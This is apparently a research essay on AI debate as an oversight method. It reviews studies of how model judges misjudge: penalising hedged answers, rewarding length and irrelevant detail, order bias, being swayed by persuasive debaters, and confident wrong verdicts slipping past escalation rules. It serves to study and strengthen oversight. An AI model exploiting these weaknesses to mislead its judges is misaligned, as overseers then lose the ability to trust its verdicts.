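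Even in separate conversations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the high-effort setting of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the longer statement a lower average probability than its unlikely part. An average can hide mistakes on individual sketches, but these results are much better than Jev's. The effect of separate conversations resembles the human results for seven-letter words, where people made fewer mistakes when they estimated both classes. A model judge that is given only the detailed account of the alarm may therefore overrate it slightly, even if the same model would get a direct comparison right.

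### How model judges treat doubt

An honest debater may also lose because a judge marks down expressions of doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this by adding phrases such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing their content.

In one test, five models judged whether an answer was correct. They had the correct answer for reference, so they did not need to use tone as a clue. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were stated plainly, 91.2% when they expressed certainty and 73.7% when they expressed doubt. Doubt also made GPT-4o reject more wrong answers, 88.6% instead of 82.1%, so it seems to have made the judge stricter with both right and wrong answers.

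In another test, the judge had to choose between a right answer and a wrong one. The last column of the table shows the case closest to a debate between an honest speaker who hedges and a confident liar.

| Judge | Right answers accepted: plain | Right answers accepted: doubtful | Right answer chosen: both plain | Right answer chosen: right one doubtful, wrong one certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 52.2% |
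| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 75.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 90.3% |

The smallest model, Llama-3-8B, did little better than chance when the right answer sounded doubtful and the wrong one sounded certain. GPT-4o lost only three percentage points in that test, although doubtful wording had affected it strongly when it judged one answer at a time. Comparing two answers directly may have drawn more attention to their content.

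The researchers also had Llama-3-70B judge GPT-4o's and GPT-3.5's answers to the same instructions. It preferred GPT-4o's answers 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added expressions of uncertainty to GPT-4o's answers, the figure fell to 22.8%. Training on verdicts like these would teach a model to stop expressing uncertainty.

The added phrases hardly affected human judges, whose accuracy was 87.3% for plain and confident answers and 87.0% for answers that expressed doubt. Like the models in the first test, these judges had the correct answer to compare with, so the result doesn't show that people ignore doubt when they have to work out the answer themselves. People choosing an adviser sometimes prefer a confident one.

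Some of the added phrases were also stronger than an ordinary hedge. One response began "I cannot provide a definitive answer" and then gave one, which a judge could mistake for a refusal. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and the larger ones were generally less affected, so these figures don't directly apply to models used as judges in late 2026.

A judge can also penalise hedging because its instructions tell it to. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses a model to grade answers to factual questions, and instructs it to mark an answer such as "maybe X or Y" as incorrect unless both candidates are correct. The model agreed with a human grader on 98% of the single-answer questions, but the human was following the same instructions. Under this rule, someone who said "a power fault or a loose connector" would get no credit, even if the power fault was the cause. The rule may be sensible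 for a quiz, but it would be a bad one for training debaters to be honest about an inconclusive log.

Asking debaters for a number instead of a phrase would avoid some of these problems. A researcher explains in Fortune (2026) that people and language models attach different probabilities to words such as "maybe" and "probably". A judge may therefore read more or less doubt into "probably a power fault" than the speaker intended, while "60%" is harder to misread.

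The evidence is less clear on whether the judge should also give a probability. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* tested eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, on investment decisions. Irrelevant cues changed which investment the models recommended, although their probability estimates stayed close to the correct ones. Jev showed the opposite pattern when choosing between a certain outcome and a gamble. Describing the outcomes as losses instead of gains raised the probability it gave the gamble by 34 percentage points, but changed only 3% of its choices. Asking a model judge for both a verdict and a probability, and treating any conflict between them as a warning, would be safer.

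### Length, detail and persuasive debaters

The clearest example of a model judge rewarding length comes from Kenton and colleagues' early training runs, in which critiques kept getting longer. The longer critiques also contained more claims, so the result doesn't separate the effect of length from that of extra detail.

Tests of irrelevant detail isolate that effect better. Imperatrice and colleagues told Jev the total of two dice, then asked it to choose a prison sentence of between three and nine months for a shoplifter. For the same facts, the average sentence was 6.3 months when the total was 2 and 6.8 months when it was 12. The dice swayed Jev less than they had swayed legal professionals in an earlier experiment. Between totals of 3 and 9, Jev's sentences differed by 0.3 months and the professionals' by 2.5 months.

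Malek and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems about people exchanging objects. In problems with one irrelevant person, adding 60 such sentences lowered DeepSeek R1's score from 75% to 50% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 50% to 20%. The score of o1 barely changed, and another model's score rose. Each condition had only 20 problems, so these figures are rough. Choosing between speakers is a different task, but a judge also has to find the few statements that matter in a long argument.

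The order in which a judge sees the answers can also affect its choice. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three older models to compare pairs of answers. The choice depended on the order in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama-3.3-70B and 66% for Qwen2.5-72B. Prompts meant to reduce bias left these rates almost unchanged and slightly worsened other errors of judgment, such as being swayed by irrelevant numbers. Warning a model judge about vivid stories might therefore achieve little. Judging each debate in both orders would at least reveal the cases in which order decided the outcome.

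A persuasive debater can mislead a model judge, as Kenton and colleagues found when they trained a model without an opponent. Adding an opponent doesn't always solve the problem. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate helped GPT-5.2 as a judge but not Claude Sonnet 4.

The October 2025 study of debaters' prior beliefs suggests that the wording of the judge's task also matters. The researchers measured which side of a question a model favoured, then had it argue for each side. The model won more debates when it argued for the side it had favoured, but judges rated its individual arguments for the other side more highly. Training that rewarded well-written arguments instead of winning ones could therefore favour arguments for positions the model would otherwise reject. The questions were matters of opinion, so arguing against a prior belief was not the same as defending a false answer.

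The experiments vary different things, and none of them gives one debater the freedom to invent details while holding the other to the truth:

| Experiment with model judges or solvers | What varied | Kind of detail |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, early training runs | Length of the critic's arguments | Length and content together |
| Imperatrice and colleagues, dice | A number placed before a criminal case | Irrelevant |
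| Malek and colleagues, arithmetic | Sentences about other people | Irrelevant, and longer |
| Jhang, character sketches | Whether the model saw the statements together | A fitting detail inside the claim |
| October 2025 study of prior beliefs | Which side the debater argued for | None |

Liu and colleagues came closer to testing true detail by adding a second reason based on real facts, but their main results concern human judges. A direct test of the worry about debate would have an honest opponent reply to three versions of the same false answer: one with no details, one with true but irrelevant details, and one with invented details that fit.

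### Using one kind of judge to check the other

The conditions that lead people to make more conjunction mistakes don't always have the same effect on models. People often failed the original Linda problem, while Jev failed only the edited version. People often ranked a combination of election results above both its parts, but GPT-5 almost never did. The phrases of doubt that made GPT-4o accept fewer right answers had almost no effect on people. These differences are useful because a second judge helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first.

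Suppose that a person picks the wrong side in 40% of debates and a model in 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right in 48% of debates and wrong in 8%. They will agree in 56%, and about one in seven of the verdicts they agree on will be wrong:

0.08 / 0.56 ≈ 0.14

If the model is wrong only in debates that also mislead the person, they will both be right in 60% and wrong in 20%. One in four of their shared verdicts will then be wrong:

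0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

That is worse than the model's own error rate of 20%, so agreement would give false reassurance. Separate error rates for people and models can't show which case applies. Researchers would have to give both judges the same debates and count the mistakes they share. Training could also increase the overlap, because a debater trained against a model judge will learn whatever persuades that model, and some of it may persuade people too.

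Bringing in a person only when the model is unsure would also be risky. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) proposes accepting Jev's verdict when Jev is confident and escalating the case otherwise. But Jev got the edited conjunction problem wrong every time, with an average confidence of about 95%, so a rule that sent cases to a person only when confidence fell below 80% would usually have accepted those wrong answers. People should therefore also check a random sample of the confident verdicts, and any verdict that changes with the wording of the question or the order of the answers.

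It is easier to get independent estimates from a model than from a person. Someone who has just rated the story of the hurried technician can't forget that rating before judging the loose connector alone, but a researcher can give the same transcript to two fresh copies of a model, asking one how probable the loose connector is and the other how probable the whole story is. If the estimate for the whole story is clearly higher, at least one of the two must be wrong, and a person can look at which details raised the estimate for the story.
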